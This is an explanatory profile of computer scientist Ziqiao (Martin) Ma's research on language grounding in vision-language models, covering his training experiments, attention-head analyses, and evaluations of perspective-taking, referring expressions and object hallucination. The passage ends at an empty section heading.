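# Ziqiao (Martin) Ma: Grounded Language Research and Work on Human-AI Alignment

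## Education, doctoral work and appointments

Ziqiao (Martin) Ma is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems connect language to what it refers to. He did his doctoral work at the University of Michigan under Joyce Chai, who works on dialogue between people and robots. Most of his papers concern vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images and text together, or agents that talk with a person while acting in a physical or simulated environment. Since 2024 he has also written about human-AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values, and organised events on it. Most of this work is based on the idea of *grounding*, a term that researchers use in more than one way.

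### What grounding means

Grounding means connecting language to something outside it, such as an object in view, an action, or what a conversation partner knows. Ma (2024) introduced the idea with examples about apples in *Language Grounding to the Visual World and Human Interactions*, a seminar talk at the University of Washington. A listener can understand "My favorite fruit is apple" without seeing an apple, but to understand "Those apples on the table look nice", the listener has to find the table and the fruit on it. When the speaker then asks a robot to bring "that apple", the robot may recognize the word and the apples but still be unable to tell which one the speaker means, so it asks and learns that the speaker wants the red one.

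In the apple story, connecting the word "apple" to the fruit is semantic grounding, while agreeing with the speaker on which apple they both mean is communicative grounding. In *Learning Language through Grounding*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace the semantic sense to a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad and the communicative sense to 1991 work in psychology by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan.

Harnad's question, known as the symbol grounding problem, is how symbols get meaning from the world and not only from other symbols. In the Washington talk, Ma illustrated it with two dictionary entries that define "asleep" as "in a state of sleep" and "sleep" as "be asleep". A reader who knew neither word could not learn either from these entries alone, but someone who has lain awake after too much coffee can connect the words to that experience.

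The rival view is distributional semantics, which goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth in the 1950s. It holds that a word's meaning is related to the words that tend to appear near it. Text-only language models apply this principle by representing each word as a list of numbers computed from its contexts. They work well enough that nobody can simply assume Harnad was right about them. Freda Shi, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo and Ma's collaborator, told students in a March 2025 lecture, *Grounded Semantics*, that researchers still disagree about whether such models encode meaning, and how much.

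The definition of grounding that Ma and four colleagues taught in 2025 also comes from Shi. Shi and colleagues define grounding as "processing the primary data with supervision from another source", where the two sources must have positive mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the primary data and Y is its ground, the condition is I(X;Y) > 0. Shi adds that some uncertainty about Y usually remains even once X is known, or H(Y|X) > 0. For example, a caption narrows down what a photograph might show, but many photographs would fit it. The definition covers both the semantic and the communicative sense of grounding, because X and Y can be a sentence and an image, or one person's utterance and another person's mental state.

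This definition is much looser than Harnad's. The tutorial counts cross-lingual grounding, in which text in one language supplies the supervision for text in another, but by Harnad's standard a second language only adds more symbols. Requiring positive mutual information is also a weak condition, since almost any two related streams of data meet it. The definition is useful for organizing a scattered literature, but it does not settle whether a system that meets it understands anything.

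In *Research Statement*, an undated page on his website, Ma writes that he "(mostly)" agrees with Shi's view. He adds that grounding and alignment are different things, and promises to explain the difference later. This remark rules out the explanation that his grounding research led into alignment because the two were the same subject all along.

The tutorial ran for three hours at NAACL 2025, the North American conference on computational linguistics. The other instructors were Shi, Jiayuan Mao of MIT, Parisa Kordjamshidi of Michigan State University, and Chai. Shi and colleagues note on the tutorial's website that Ma presented two parts, one on how machines learn the meanings of individual words and the other on building grounding into large vision-language models. The closing discussion addressed whether grounding will emerge by itself as models grow or whether developers should train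 for it directly, a recurring question in Ma's own experiments.

### Degrees and the SLED lab

Ma earned two bachelor's degrees through a joint programme between Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Michigan. According to the homepage he maintained until December 2024, he studied electrical and computer engineering in Shanghai from September 2017 to August 2021, and computer science in Ann Arbor, with a minor in mathematics, from September 2019 to May 2021. He began the Michigan PhD in computer science and engineering in September 2021 and combined it with a certificate in cognitive science. The certificate is relevant to his research, because he takes many of his questions from the study of how children learn words and how people take one another's point of view.

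Chai directs the Situated Language and Embodied Dialogue (SLED) group. "Situated" language is language whose meaning depends on where people use it, such as "that apple." "Embodied" dialogue is conversation with an agent that has a real or simulated body and can act. Chai describes the underlying interest as how experience of the physical world and social interaction shape the way language is learned and used. She gives an evolutionary reason for her emphasis on perception, saying in the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society's *Building a Blueprint for Better LLMs* that humans acquired language only about 70,000 years ago, long after they could see and find their way around.

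Ma's early papers in the group were about agents of this kind. He was first author of DOROTHIE (2022), on spoken dialogue with self-driving agents when something unexpected happens, and one of nine authors of DANLI (2022), on an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. By the end of July 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 17 published papers under his name, excluding preprints. He was first author of four and last author of one. Chai co-authored 16 of the 17, so the published work is largely that of a lab.

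### SimBot, industry posts and awards

Ma's best-known activity as a student was competing on SEAGULL, the Michigan team that won the first SimBot Challenge in June 2023. Amazon ran this university competition as part of its Alexa Prize. Each team had to build a virtual robot that does household jobs in a simulated environment by talking with its user. UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC team wins third place in first-ever Amazon SimBot challenge* (2023) gives making coffee and cleaning a room as examples. Alexa customers could start a session by saying "Alexa, play with robot", and their feedback helped decide which five teams reached the final phase.

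*SEAGULL* (2023), the team's technical paper, describes a modular system. One module converted the user's words into a logical representation of what the user wanted. A neural vision module detected objects, their states (such as whether a door was open) and their relative positions. A state tracker combined the two outputs into a running estimate of the state of the room, the user's intent and progress on the task. A central policy used that estimate to choose the next skill, such as moving, planning or speaking to the user.

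Nine people shared the credit for the $500,000 first prize, so it is not evidence about Ma's individual work. Amazon Science named Yichi Zhang as the student leader and Chai as the faculty adviser. Jiayi Pan, the team's only undergraduate, said in an interview with the UM-SJTU Joint Institute that developing the vision module was Pan's main work. Ma, interviewed for the same article, said the project had led to an internship with the Alexa AI team, working on joint models of vision and language.

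Ma's first research post in industry was an applied scientist internship at Amazon in Sunnyvale from May to August 2023, in the group later known as Amazon AGI. In January 2024 he joined Adobe Research in San Jose as a research scientist intern, and he was still working there part-time that December. A paper from April 2026 lists him as affiliated with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

*World-to-Words*, which Ma wrote as first author with Pan and Chai, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2023, the main annual conference in computational linguistics. The paper is about how a vision-language model can learn new words by tying them to objects in images. In 2024, Ma received the Weinberg Cognitive Science Fellowship, which paid for part of his doctoral research, and the Rackham Doctoral Intern Fellowship from Michigan's graduate school. The Rackham fellowship coincided with his Adobe internship and,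 judging by its name, may have been connected to it, though Ma does not link the two on his homepage. In 2022, the university gave him an Outstanding Graduate Student Instructor Award for his teaching.

### Teaching, mentoring and workshops

Ma taught on Michigan's introductory AI course in winter 2021, while still an undergraduate, and was graduate student instructor for its natural language processing course in autumn 2022 and autumn 2024. He advertised the 2024 course as an "LLM-edition". He had earlier assisted on courses in Shanghai that ranged from programming and AI to physics labs and academic writing. He was third author of a 2023 paper, led by Shane Storks, on beginners' experiences of trying to reproduce published results in language processing.

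Ma often mentored younger researchers while working with them on his own first-author papers, which is unusual for someone who was a student himself. He named five researchers whom he had mentored or co-mentored by the end of 2024, and all had gone on to doctoral programmes at Georgia Tech, Michigan or Berkeley. Four of them are co-authors on his first-author papers. Pan worked on *World-to-Words*, Jacob Sansom and Run Peng on a 2023 paper about theory of mind (the ability to work out what others see, know, believe or want), and Zekun Wang on a 2025 study of interactive word learning.

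In August 2024 Ma helped to organise SpLU-RoboNLP, a workshop at ACL in Bangkok on spatial language and grounded communication for robotics. It was the fourth combined meeting of researchers interested in how people talk about space and those interested in robots that have to act on such talk. Kordjamshidi, his fellow instructor on the tutorial, had organised several of the earlier meetings. The following year Ma co-organised a workshop on human-AI alignment, a different area of his work.

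### Video and 3D scenes, and the present position

Alongside his language research, Ma has worked on models that edit or reconstruct scenes. He was third author of VEGGIE (March 2025), on editing video from written instructions, and first author of 4D-LRM (June 2025), a model that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions of space plus time. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026), on which Ma and Xueyang Yu were joint first authors, addresses long inputs. Its model receives images taken from known camera positions at different moments and has to render the scene from a new position at a new moment. It stores what it has seen in "fast weights", temporary parameters that it keeps adjusting as it reads the images, while its ordinary weights stay fixed after training. An earlier method adjusted the fast weights after each large chunk of input but let them drift freely, so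 later chunks could overwrite what the model had learned from earlier ones. The new method adds a correction after every adjustment: θ_new = θ′ − λF(θ′ − θ*). Here θ′ is a weight just after the adjustment, θ* is an anchor that follows a moving average of the weight's past values, F estimates the weight's importance from the size of its recent changes, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor. The correction pulls important weights back towards their anchors while leaving unimportant ones free to move. In one comparison with the input split into four chunks, it raised image quality on test scenes from 26.9 to 30.0 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio. Error on the training data rose slightly, as would be expected if the earlier method had been overfitting.

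Fast Spatial Memory is best counted as computer vision, since it is trained without language and learns only by comparing its rendered images with real ones. Ma and colleagues mention robotics and embodied AI as possible uses. Remembering where things were could help a robot fetch the right object, but that application is a hope for later work.

As of December 2026, neither the award of Ma's doctorate nor his current post is confirmed. In December 2024 he expected to receive the PhD in May 2026, and the April 2026 paper lists both the MIT-IBM lab and Michigan as his affiliations. Around mid-2026, his profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, read "Now @marstin-thinky", which is the name of another account, not an employer.

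## Training experiments on how models learn grounded words

Ma has trained some models directly to connect words with things and others only to predict words, to see whether the connection forms anyway. In 2023 he explicitly trained a model to match words to objects, and in 2024 he gave one a teacher to imitate. In 2025 he and his co-authors trained models only on next-word prediction and searched their internal workings for the connection. Because the researchers trained these models themselves, they could change one factor at a time.

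### Naming an object and locating it

A model can fill a gap in a caption correctly for the wrong reason. Ma, Pan and Chai (2023), in *World-to-Words*, give the example of a photo of a small yellow boat and a large white one. If the caption lacks the word for the yellow boat, a model may supply "boat" because of the white one. Their task therefore requires the model to predict the missing word and draw a box around the object it refers to. An answer counts as correct if the model's first guess is the right word and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is more than half the area they cover together.

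The team's model, OctoBERT, learned from about 30,000 images with 150,000 captions. Its three training objectives were to fill in masked words, draw boxes around objects, and match each object with its word. For the matching objective, the model predicted which position in the caption each object belonged to. Training also pulled the internal representations of a word and its object together and pushed unrelated pairs apart. For comparison, the team trained a copy without the matching objective and added grounding training only afterwards.

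On 60 words from the training vocabulary, OctoBERT both predicted the missing word and located the object correctly 47.0% of the time, against 28.9% for the comparison model. ViLT paired with MDETR, two existing models that had learned from far more data, scored 19.8%. Nearly all of OctoBERT's lead over the comparison model came from locating the object, since on naming alone the scores were 66.9% and 63.9%. Ma and colleagues claim that the matching objective made training ten times more efficient, but this holds only for locating objects. After 10,000 steps OctoBERT already located objects better than the comparison model did after 100,000, but it was still slightly worse at predicting the missing words.

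The team also excluded 31 words from this training, along with every image whose caption contained one of them. OctoBERT rarely named these objects correctly (4.2%), but it located 61.3% of them, close to its 66.8% on familiar words. For a picture of three men seated on an elephant, it predicted the word "animal" but still located the elephant.

The model then received as few as eight captioned images per new word, without boxes. The team measured progress with a score that combines how improbable the model rated the word with the error of its box, where lower is better. For "pizza" the score fell from 10.70 to 1.47, while the comparison model's fell from 9.59 to 2.21. With 24 examples the two were almost level, at 1.19 and 1.25, so for this word the main benefit of early grounding was that the model needed fewer examples. Children can also learn roughly what a new word refers to from very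 few examples, an ability psychologists call fast mapping.

The parallel with children is loose, however. OctoBERT's text component came from RoBERTa, a language model whose training text probably included the word "pizza" many times. OctoBERT was therefore more like someone who has read about pizza and sees one for the first time. In a separate analysis, which included versions without RoBERTa's prior training, the words most familiar to people tended to be harder for the models. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because wild animals and musical instruments are common in internet images but rare in daily life.

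In *GROUNDHOG*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea at the level of pixels. They trained a model on 2.5 million text-image pairs to link phrases to exact outlines, where earlier models used boxes. One component proposes the outlines and another matches them to phrases, so when the model makes an error, a user can see whether it missed the object or matched it to the wrong words.

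### Attempts, demonstrations and rewards

*World-to-Words* left out the social side of word learning, in which children talk with adults who respond to what they say. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) built a simple version of that exchange in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, with Ma and Zekun Wang as equal first authors. Their student model works only with text, so a teacher's feedback is the outside source that grounds its language.

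The student is a small GPT-2 language model that starts with random weights. In an interactive step it receives the first five tokens of a real sentence (words or pieces of words) and completes it, which is its attempt. The teacher, a GPT-2 model that has already completed 100,000 training steps, continues the same opening as a demonstration. A third model then scores both texts by estimating the training step n̂ at which a normally trained model would typically produce such text. If the student is at step n, the reward is

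r = log(n̂/n).

Text typical of step 5,000 therefore gets a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000. Reinforcement learning on both scored texts makes the student more likely to produce highly rewarded text. Each interactive step follows three steps of ordinary next-word prediction.

This technique comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for adjusting an already trained language model to people's preferences. Ma and colleagues used it instead to teach a model its first words, and no human judged the output. The study shares the technique with alignment research but does not address an alignment problem.

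The team compared four kinds of training on two bodies of text, with five random starts each. They counted a word as learned once the student model's surprisal for it had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level, and they also averaged over stricter thresholds of up to 95%. The table gives results, converted from logarithms to approximate training steps, for common words on the BabyLM corpus, much of which is transcribed speech.

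| Training | Steps to the halfway point | Steps averaged over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction only | 870 | 1,510 |
| With attempts only | 790 | 1,580 |
| With demonstrations only | 400 | 1,410 |
| With attempts and demonstrations | 130 | 890 |

Attempts without a teacher had little effect. The full method reached the halfway point almost seven times faster than ordinary training, but its advantage was less than twofold on the broader measure. On that measure, demonstrations alone did better than the full method in one of the four combinations of text and vocabulary.

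To test whether the student benefited simply from receiving extra text, the researchers trained a model on the same kinds of attempts and demonstrations through ordinary prediction, without rewards. It learned at almost exactly the normal pace. When they barred the teacher from using 40 chosen words, the student learned those words later, but eventually picked them up from the corpus and its own attempts.

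By the end of training, the ordinary model had caught up in vocabulary, and the two models scored almost the same on later tests of language understanding. The method therefore teaches early words in fewer steps, but the number of steps doesn't measure total compute, because each interactive step also needs a teacher that has already trained for ten times as long as the student will, plus a scoring model with seven billion parameters.

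Ma and colleagues warn against applying the result to children, who hear far fewer clean demonstrations. They also found that how often a word appeared in the student's own attempts strongly predicted learning for function words and predicates, but less strongly for nouns. They suggest that concrete nouns need a connection to the non-linguistic world, which this student did not have.

### Grounding from ordinary word prediction

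In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed both the matching lessons and the teacher. Shuyu Wu, Ma and Xiaoxi Luo were equal first authors, and Freda Shi and Joyce Chai were joint advisers. The paper came out as a preprint in October 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their main data came from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. The transcripts include notes on what is happening, so a child's remark that their favourite animal is the horse might come with a note that the child painted a picture of a horse. The team gave every word two entries in the model's vocabulary, one for scene notes and one for speech. The two entries for "horse" start as unrelated numbers, and any link between them has to come from training.

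To test for a link, the researchers gave the model a scene in which a child asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this", and measured the probability of the spoken word "book". They replaced "book" in the scene with another noun, such as "toy", and measured the probability of "book" again. They repeated this for 100 nouns, with ten contexts per noun and each of the other 99 nouns as a replacement.

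Ma wrote an online notebook about how the project developed. According to the notebook, the first test sentence was "I love reading", which favours "book" whatever the scene contains, so the team switched to more neutral wording. An early draft of the notebook is titled *How We Did This Curiosity-Driven Research?*. A complete copy carried the title of an unrelated post, *Test-Time Training Done Better* (2025), and the page has since changed.

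The measure is surprisal, s = −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the word. Grounding information gain is the average drop in surprisal when the matching scene word replaces a mismatched one:

G = average of [s(word | mismatched scene) − s(word | matching scene)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a matching scene raises the probability of "book" from 0.05 to 0.20. Surprisal then falls from about 4.3 bits to 2.3, a gain of 2 bits, because each doubling of the probability lowers surprisal by one bit.

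Wu and colleagues trained three types of network from scratch, with five random seeds for each. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, can directly access any earlier token. Mamba-2 and the older LSTM both keep a running summary of earlier tokens, but Mamba-2 is better at retaining and retrieving particular items. In Transformers and Mamba-2, surprisal kept falling when the scene matched and levelled off early when it did not. In the LSTM, the two curves stayed close together.

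The team attributes the LSTM's failure to its design, but its training settings may also have contributed. The LSTM used the same learning rate as the Transformer, while Mamba-2's was eight times higher.

### Co-occurrence and its limits

To test whether a model had learned only that the two "book" tokens tend to appear in the same stretch of text, the team checked how well co-occurrence predicted which words had the largest grounding gain. In Transformers and Mamba-2, the prediction improved early in training and then got worse, while the gain kept growing.

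In the notebook, Ma describes a more direct test that the October 2025 preprint leaves out. About a third of the 512-token chunks in the training data contained both a scene word and its spoken counterpart. The researchers removed increasing shares of these chunks and retrained a Transformer each time. The gap between matching and mismatched scenes shrank but remained noticeable even after they had removed all of these chunks.

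This rules out memorized direct pairs as the whole explanation, but indirect statistical links could survive the removal. If "horse" in the scene often appears near the spoken word "ride", and "ride" often appears near the spoken word "horse", a model could connect the two "horse" tokens through "ride" without ever meeting them together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a related result for the names of months. The pattern in which models arrange the months persisted after every sentence containing two of them was removed. The paper also proves that such robustness arises naturally when a hidden common factor controls which words appear together. The gap Ma found is therefore compatible with distributional semantics.

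### The attention heads that carry the link

The researchers next looked for the link inside a 12-layer Transformer, whose attention heads move information from some positions in the input to others. The flow of information from scene words to the point where the model predicts the spoken word was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Ma notes in the notebook that this flow began to rise around step 4,500, just when co-occurrence started to lose its predictive power.

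Some attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the scene word directly to the position just before the spoken word. The team called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence followed that route. They then set the output of these heads to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer.

After 20,000 training steps, average surprisal with a matching scene was 4.77. Switching off random heads barely changed it (4.76), but switching off the aggregate heads, of which there were about seven on average, raised it to 5.62. This means the typical probability of the right word fell roughly by half. At step 500 there were almost no aggregate heads, and switching them off had no effect.

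Some of this contrast arises because the team selected the heads for their influence on the prediction. But they also selected "gather" heads, which collect information at the scene word, by influence, and switching those off did no harm, so the route from the scene word to the prediction seems to matter.

The resulting ability is still modest. Seeing the matching scene makes the right word more likely, but a surprisal of 4.77 means that its typical probability is still below 4%.

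### From scene notes to images

The scene tokens in the CHILDES experiment are text that a transcriber wrote, so the experiment shows a model connecting one set of symbols to another. This meets Shi's broad definition of grounding but not Harnad's requirement of a link to sensory experience. Wu and colleagues emphasize that Harnad requires a causal connection between a symbol and its referent. Their intervention establishes a causal connection inside the network, between a scene token and a prediction, but the CHILDES version involves no actual horse or book.

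The team therefore repeated the work with dialogues about photographs. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text, turned each photograph into a series of patches that replaced the scene words. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the picture containing the object. The same pattern appeared, but the effect was smaller.

Aggregate heads mattered here too, since surprisal at the end of training was 7.69 with the network intact, 8.11 with random heads turned off and 8.96 with the aggregate heads turned off. Ma also tried an untrained version of DINOv2 and still found an advantage for matching images, though the advantage grew much more slowly. The image experiment is the better evidence for grounding in something like Harnad's sense, although the model only receives pictures and cannot handle or use the things they show.

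The researchers also found heads with the same behaviour in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale vision-language model with seven billion parameters. This finding illustrates the idea but does not test it, because they looked at examples without switching any heads off. LLaVA's image component had also learned from captions, so its image tokens already carried information about language.

### Whether language models have a grounding problem

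The philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks the whole search rests on a confusion. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), he argues that Harnad's problem is specific to one theory of the mind, in which thinking consists of manipulating unconscious inner symbols. Nobody uses those symbols in conversation, so something else has to connect them to the world. But words, on his account, get their meaning from a community's shared norms for using them, and a language model can learn those norms from the traces they leave in text.

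Gubelmann applies this to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be found out when an islander asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. Gubelmann replies that if the octopus had also listened to experts who talked constantly about fighting bears, it could have given good advice without ever encountering a stick.

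Inner symbols might still need grounding, but Gubelmann denies that language models have such symbols, calling the models "connectionist, statistical devices that have no intrinsic symbolic structure". Mollo and Millière (2023) disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think that the lists of numbers inside a model face a version of Harnad's problem and that training can solve it. They argue that training that rewards something beyond text prediction, such as factual accuracy, favours internal states that track features of the world.

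Ma replies that symbolic structure does emerge. The researchers followed it through training, traced it to particular attention heads and tested it by switching those heads off. He thinks researchers should use experiments to find out whether a model has such structure, rather than decide in advance.

Gubelmann concedes that decisive reasons to posit inner symbols would reopen the argument. Those reasons would have to resemble the ones once given for a "language of thought" in people, who can build endlessly many new sentences and draw systematic inferences. An aggregate head carries information from one token to the prediction of another, which falls well short of that. It also doesn't challenge Gubelmann's claim that words get their meaning from shared norms. The models' progress is a stronger challenge, because Gubelmann judged in 2024 that they were poor at deductive inference, and this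 is no longer true of the best ones.

In the notebook, Ma writes that teaching models which words go with which objects is still useful because it speeds up learning and makes models more reliable, especially when data are scarce. He cites *World-to-Words* in support. He also proposes monitoring aggregate heads to catch unreliable output before a model produces it, but the experiments did not test this.

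## Tests of perspective, reference and visual accuracy in models

Ma has also tested finished models, most of which other groups had trained. Such studies can show that a model fails at a specific task under controlled conditions, but the researchers don't control the training, so they usually have to guess why it fails. Later models may also behave differently.

### Theory of mind outside stories

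In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether language models had acquired a theory of mind. Michal Kosinski had given models short stories based on classic tests for children. In one type, someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the model has to say where the first person thinks it is. Some took the models' answers as a sign that the ability had emerged by itself, but Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail.

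In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) argued that stories were the wrong way to test models for theory of mind. The classic tests appear in psychology papers that the models had probably seen in training, and many newer stories come from templates whose wording can give the answer away. Most tests also cover only a small part of theory of mind.

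To show what existing benchmarks were missing, the team borrowed a classification from a review of tests for children up to age five. It has seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or otherwise sense) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm or deception. Most of the 21 benchmarks in their main table dealt with beliefs or intentions. Only three required the tested system to act in an environment and communicate with others there. Two of the three came from Chai's group, and Ma co-authored one of them, so the paper partly argues for work the lab was already doing.

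The team wanted researchers to place the model inside a shared environment. A simulator can randomize rooms, objects and movements, so the model is unlikely to have encountered the same case before. It also includes details that stories tend to leave out, such as who can see what and how two agents coordinate. Ma and colleagues admit that a model can still rely on shortcuts if the simulator varies too little.

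Their pilot experiment used a simple grid of rooms and included nine theory-of-mind tasks and one check on basic understanding, each with 100 cases. In the belief task, an agent called Green puts a ball in Room 2 while another, Red, watches. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and then Green moves the ball to Room 3. The correct answer is that Red still believes the ball is in Room 2. In a harder version, the question is what Green thinks Red believes.

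GPT-4 did best at predicting an agent's next subgoal, scoring 91%, or 96% after seeing one worked example. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were weaker at recognizing preferences, limits on what an agent could see, gaps in its knowledge, and beliefs about beliefs. On the basic check, which asked what object was closest after a series of moves, GPT-4 scored 83% without an example and 95% with one. Some of its other errors may therefore have come from losing track of positions.

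The pilot falls short of what the argument calls for, because the researchers described the grid and the moves to the models in text and asked multiple-choice questions. The models were still reading about other agents, though in much more detail than in a story. Ma and colleagues call the pilot a proof of concept. They tested two models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

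### Three places to the left of a car

Even a phrase as simple as "left of the car" can mean different places depending on the viewpoint. Suppose a viewer sees a car from the side, with its nose pointing left. A woman stands at the left of the scene, facing right, towards the car. For the viewer, "left of the car" is the space by its nose. For the woman, it is the side of the car farthest from the viewer. If "left" means the car's own left, as a driver would use the word, it is the side nearest the viewer.

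Each of these viewpoints is a frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tests which frame models use and whether they can switch. Jayjun Lee, Zheyuan Zhang and Fengyuan Hu were equal first authors, and Ma was last author. The images show a basketball at one of 36 positions around an object with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa, and a woman as the listener. The model answers questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?", sometimes with a viewpoint specified. The English version of the test has 57,600 cases.

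The team compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no". An answer was correct if "yes" was more probable when the ball was within 90 degrees of the named direction, and not otherwise. Because many models lean towards "yes", the researchers also rescaled each model's "yes" probabilities to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with a smooth ideal:

λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1)/2.

Here θ is the angle between the ball's position and the named direction. For "left", λ is 1 when the ball is exactly to the left, 0.5 when it is directly in front or behind, and 0 when it is exactly to the right. The error is the root mean square difference between the rescaled probabilities and λ.

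When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models tended to use the viewer's frame, as English speakers usually do. The other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear tendency. When the question specified the viewer's frame, InternLM-XComposer2 was right 85.6% of the time and GPT-4o 78.3%. When it specified the car's or the woman's frame, all nine models scored close to chance (50%).

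GLaMM is relevant to Ma's wider argument for grounding because it was specially trained to link phrases to regions of an image. It was almost never wrong about which objects were present, but its accuracy in the viewer's frame was 47.2%, the same as if it had always answered "yes". Lee and colleagues conclude that learning to locate objects does not by itself teach a model how they are arranged. GLaMM did better on the second measure, with an error of 0.23, against 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for random answers. Its probabilities changed with the ball's position around the object, but they rarely fell low enough to produce a "no".

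The researchers also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. English speakers treat a ball as if it faced them, so "in front of the ball" means on the near side, but they keep their own left and right. Tamil speakers tend to treat front and back the same way but reverse left and right. Hausa speakers tend to treat the ball as facing the same way they do, which puts its "front" on the far side. GPT-4o followed the English convention in both languages. Its error in Tamil was 0.40 by the English convention and 0.55 by the Tamil one, and its error in Hausa was 0.41 by the English convention and 0.53 by the Hausa one. The team translated the questions with Google's translation software and checked them by translating them back, but part of the English influence could still have come from the translations.

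Lee and colleagues suspect that the models favour the viewer's frame because internet captions usually describe a picture as it appears on a screen. They did not test this, which would have required training models on different captions.

### Describing one object among several

*Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe an object, such as a particular apple, so that a listener can pick it out. Ma and Jing Ding were equal first authors. Pragmatics is the study of how people use language in context. The team took its standard from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs but no more.

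The team built RefOI, a dataset of 1,485 images with one marked object in each. About half the objects belong to categories in MSCOCO, an image collection often used to train models. Roughly two-thirds of the images contain at least one other object of the same kind as the marked one. People gave three written and two spoken descriptions of each marked object, and eight models described the same objects. Human participants then saw each image without the mark, read a description, and either clicked on the object or reported that no object or several objects matched.

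The first failure was that many of the models' descriptions fitted more than one object. GPT-4o did best of the eight models, but listeners found the right object from only 59.8% of its descriptions, compared with 92.2% of people's spoken ones. GPT-4o's success rate was 83.3% when the object was the only one of its kind and 48.1% when there were others, while people's rate barely changed. So GPT-4o could usually tell what the object was, but often left out what distinguished it from others of the same kind.

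The second failure was needless detail. Annotators marked the words that helped them find the object, and the team counted the unmarked words in successful descriptions. The table shows GPT-4o's results with different instructions.

| Speaker | Listener found the object | Description fitted several objects | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard request | 59.8% | 24.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 52.8% |
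| GPT-4o, brief, "think step by step" | 65.6% | 17.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o, brief, with Grice's principles | 63.5% | 19.8% | 62.4% |
| People, written | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| People, spoken | 92.2% | 0.7% | 9.2% |

The 89.8% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the standard request did not ask for brevity and models often began with words like "The object in the red box is", which don't help a listener who cannot see the box. But asking GPT-4o to be brief also made it less clear, and the prompts that made it clearer brought back some of the extra words. None of the four came close to human speakers in brevity or clarity.

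The third failure was in choosing which feature to mention when any of several would identify the target. The researchers made 625 simple pictures of two shapes in which the target could be called "the left one", "the smaller one", "the lighter one" or "the square one". People became much more likely to mention a difference as it grew more obvious, and they slightly preferred position to size. The models' preferences changed far less. This evidence is narrower than the rest because the published comparison covers only three sizes of one model, LLaVA.

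Ma and colleagues also found that automatic scores did not reveal these problems. CogVLM-Grounding had the best or nearly the best scores on most automatic measures when asked to be brief, but human listeners understood only 33.5% of its descriptions. The team also used the model as an artificial listener, and it agreed with human listeners only about two-thirds of the time. In one picture with several cookies, GPT-4o described "a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface". The artificial listener picked the most prominent cookie, which happened to be the right one, although the description also fitted others. Training a model to get correct choices from such a listener could therefore teach it to give vague descriptions.

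CogVLM-Grounding's low score also suggests that training a model to match words with image regions improves semantic grounding more than communicative grounding. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach models to communicate during training and cannot rely on better prompts. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) later gave this some support, using different data. Wright and Suhr trained models using a simulation of where a listener's eyes would move while hearing each word. The average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, yet human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%.

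### Naming several objects at once

A model can also name things that are not there, which is called hallucination. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* whether this happens more often when a model has to identify several objects together. Ma was one of three equal first authors. In one example, GPT-4V recognized a whisk beside a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but called it a fork when it had to name several objects at once.

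Their test marks five objects in an image and asks the model to choose a name for each from a list of 50. On images outside the training sets, with five objects chosen at random, LLaVA-34B was right 51.7% of the time when asked about one object at a time and 29.3% when asked about all five together. GPT-4o scored about the same both ways (63.5% and 63.3%). It did worse when the five objects were all different (54.5%) than when they were all of one kind (80.3%), but the gap was almost the same when it named them one by one. GPT-4o's difficulty therefore seems to have come from the images rather than from naming five objects together.

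In one experiment, LLaVA models were over 90% accurate on rows of identical objects when the researchers supplied the correct answers for the earlier objects. To test whether the models were recognizing the objects or repeating the previous answer, the researchers used images with four objects of one kind followed by a fifth of another. Accuracy on the fifth object fell almost to zero, and nearly every error repeated the earlier name. The models had named these fifth objects correctly 23.4% of the time when asked about them alone, and 19.2% when they came first in the row. The researchers exposed this shortcut just by changing the order, without any access to training. Ma's later suggestion that aggregate heads could warn of unreliable output addresses errors of this general kind.

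### Where a person is looking

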